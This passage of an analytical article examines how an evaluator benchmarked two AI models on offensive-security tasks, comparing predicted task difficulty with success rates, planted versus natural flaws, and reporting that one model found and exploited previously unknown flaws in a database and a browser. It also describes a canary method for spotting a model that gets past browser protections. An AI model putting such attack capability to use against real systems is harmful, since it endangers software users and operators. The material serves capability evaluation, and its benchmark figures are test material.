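Since Irregular doesn't know the solutions, it has to predict how hard each task is. It considers how complex the product is, how closely other researchers have already examined it, what defences it has and how many steps an attack would probably need. Irregular then rates each task Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. After the runs, it compares the predictions with how the models did.

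Irregular also looks for partial progress, which makes failures easier to interpret. On one phone, it installed an app with a distinctive name. A web browser can't legitimately access the names of other apps on the phone, so if the name appears in the reasoning of a model working through the browser, the model has almost certainly got past a protection, even if it never reaches the objective. Evaluators can use markers like this to distinguish a model that found a real flaw from one that found nothing, but they still can't tell whether the second model missed a flaw or there was none to find.

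Real products change, and a new flaw becomes known once somebody publishes it. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same benchmark version and at the same time.

In a comparison of that kind, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
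| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If the predictions were accurate, success rates should fall from each band to the next. Instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rises slightly from Easy to Hard, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. Irregular acknowledges that the prediction for a single task can be wrong and recommends looking at the whole suite. But errors on single tasks should largely cancel out within a band if it has enough tasks. The results suggest that Irregular's idea of difficulty, at least below the Elite band, doesn't match what is difficult for these models. This is a serious problem for a benchmark that relies on predicted difficulty to interpret its scores, though it doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same tasks.

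The discoveries themselves are less open to dispute. GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and exploited it to run its own code on the server. The flaw affected several versions, including the latest. The model also found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox around web pages, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over an ordinary browser. As with Credential Guard on Zero Energy, the realism of a test on real software depends on which protections the testers leave on.

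Irregular and AISI can both be right in their seemingly conflicting findings, because "hardened" covers a wide range of targets. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. AISI considers that its Zero Energy results support giving the two Astra models OpenAI's top cyber-risk rating, Critical. A model gets that rating if it meets either of two conditions, one of which is carrying out new kinds of attack "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". A company network that follows good practice but lacks a few protections is probably a much easier target than a product whose maker has spent years fixing the flaws that outside researchers report.

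### Irregular's three suites

Irregular also tested both models on suites of tasks it had designed. The network attack simulations are short atomic tasks. CyScenarioBench consists of long attack scenarios, which Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* presents as the next step after atomic tasks.

| Suite | Designed path or flaw | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | No | 38% | 15% |
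| CyScenarioBench | Yes | 59% | 27% |
| Network attack simulation | Yes | 100% | 94% |

Both models did worst on FrontierCyber, the suite with nothing planted, but the gap between it and the designed suites doesn't measure how much planting helps. GPT-6 Astra scored 21 percentage points lower on FrontierCyber than on the scenarios and 62 points lower than on the network simulations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gaps were 12 and 79 points. Each model's scores on the two designed suites differ by more than its scenario and FrontierCyber scores do, so something other than planting must have a large effect.

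Difficulty is the obvious possible explanation for the higher scores on tests with planted attack paths. Irregular can make its designed tasks as hard as it likes. According to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, models scored close to zero on its hardest short tasks until the middle of 2025, although those tasks all had designed solutions. The comparison depends just as much on the mix of tasks in FrontierCyber. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the Easy band and 59% on the designed scenarios, so the apparent advantage of planting disappears when only Easy tasks are counted. The advantage would have looked larger if FrontierCyber had contained more Elite tasks.

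The suites also test different things. Much of FrontierCyber involves finding flaws in a single product, whereas a scenario requires a model to plan a long operation and recover from mistakes. The scores are also not all calculated the same way. GPT-6 Astra's 59% is an average success rate, but it succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios.

A comparison of how much the newer model improved on each set of tasks is more reliable. Irregular describes FrontierCyber as the suite with the largest improvement, which is true in relative terms, because the share of tasks solved rose about 2.5-fold there and success on the scenarios rose about 2.2-fold. In percentage points, however, the scenarios gained more, 32 against 23. The odds of success rose by similar factors, about 3.5 on FrontierCyber and 3.9 on the scenarios. So although the suites can't show how much planting a solution inflates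 a score, they give no sign that the progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was confined to tests with a planted solution.

A fairer measurement of the advantage would use the same flaw in both kinds of test. Irregular knows of several natural flaws that GPT-6 Astra found in real products. It could build a scenario around one of them, with the clues and verified attack path that designers usually supply. Separate runs of a model that has never seen the flaw could then attempt the original task and the scenario. Any difference in success would come from the design of the test, not the difficulty of the flaw.
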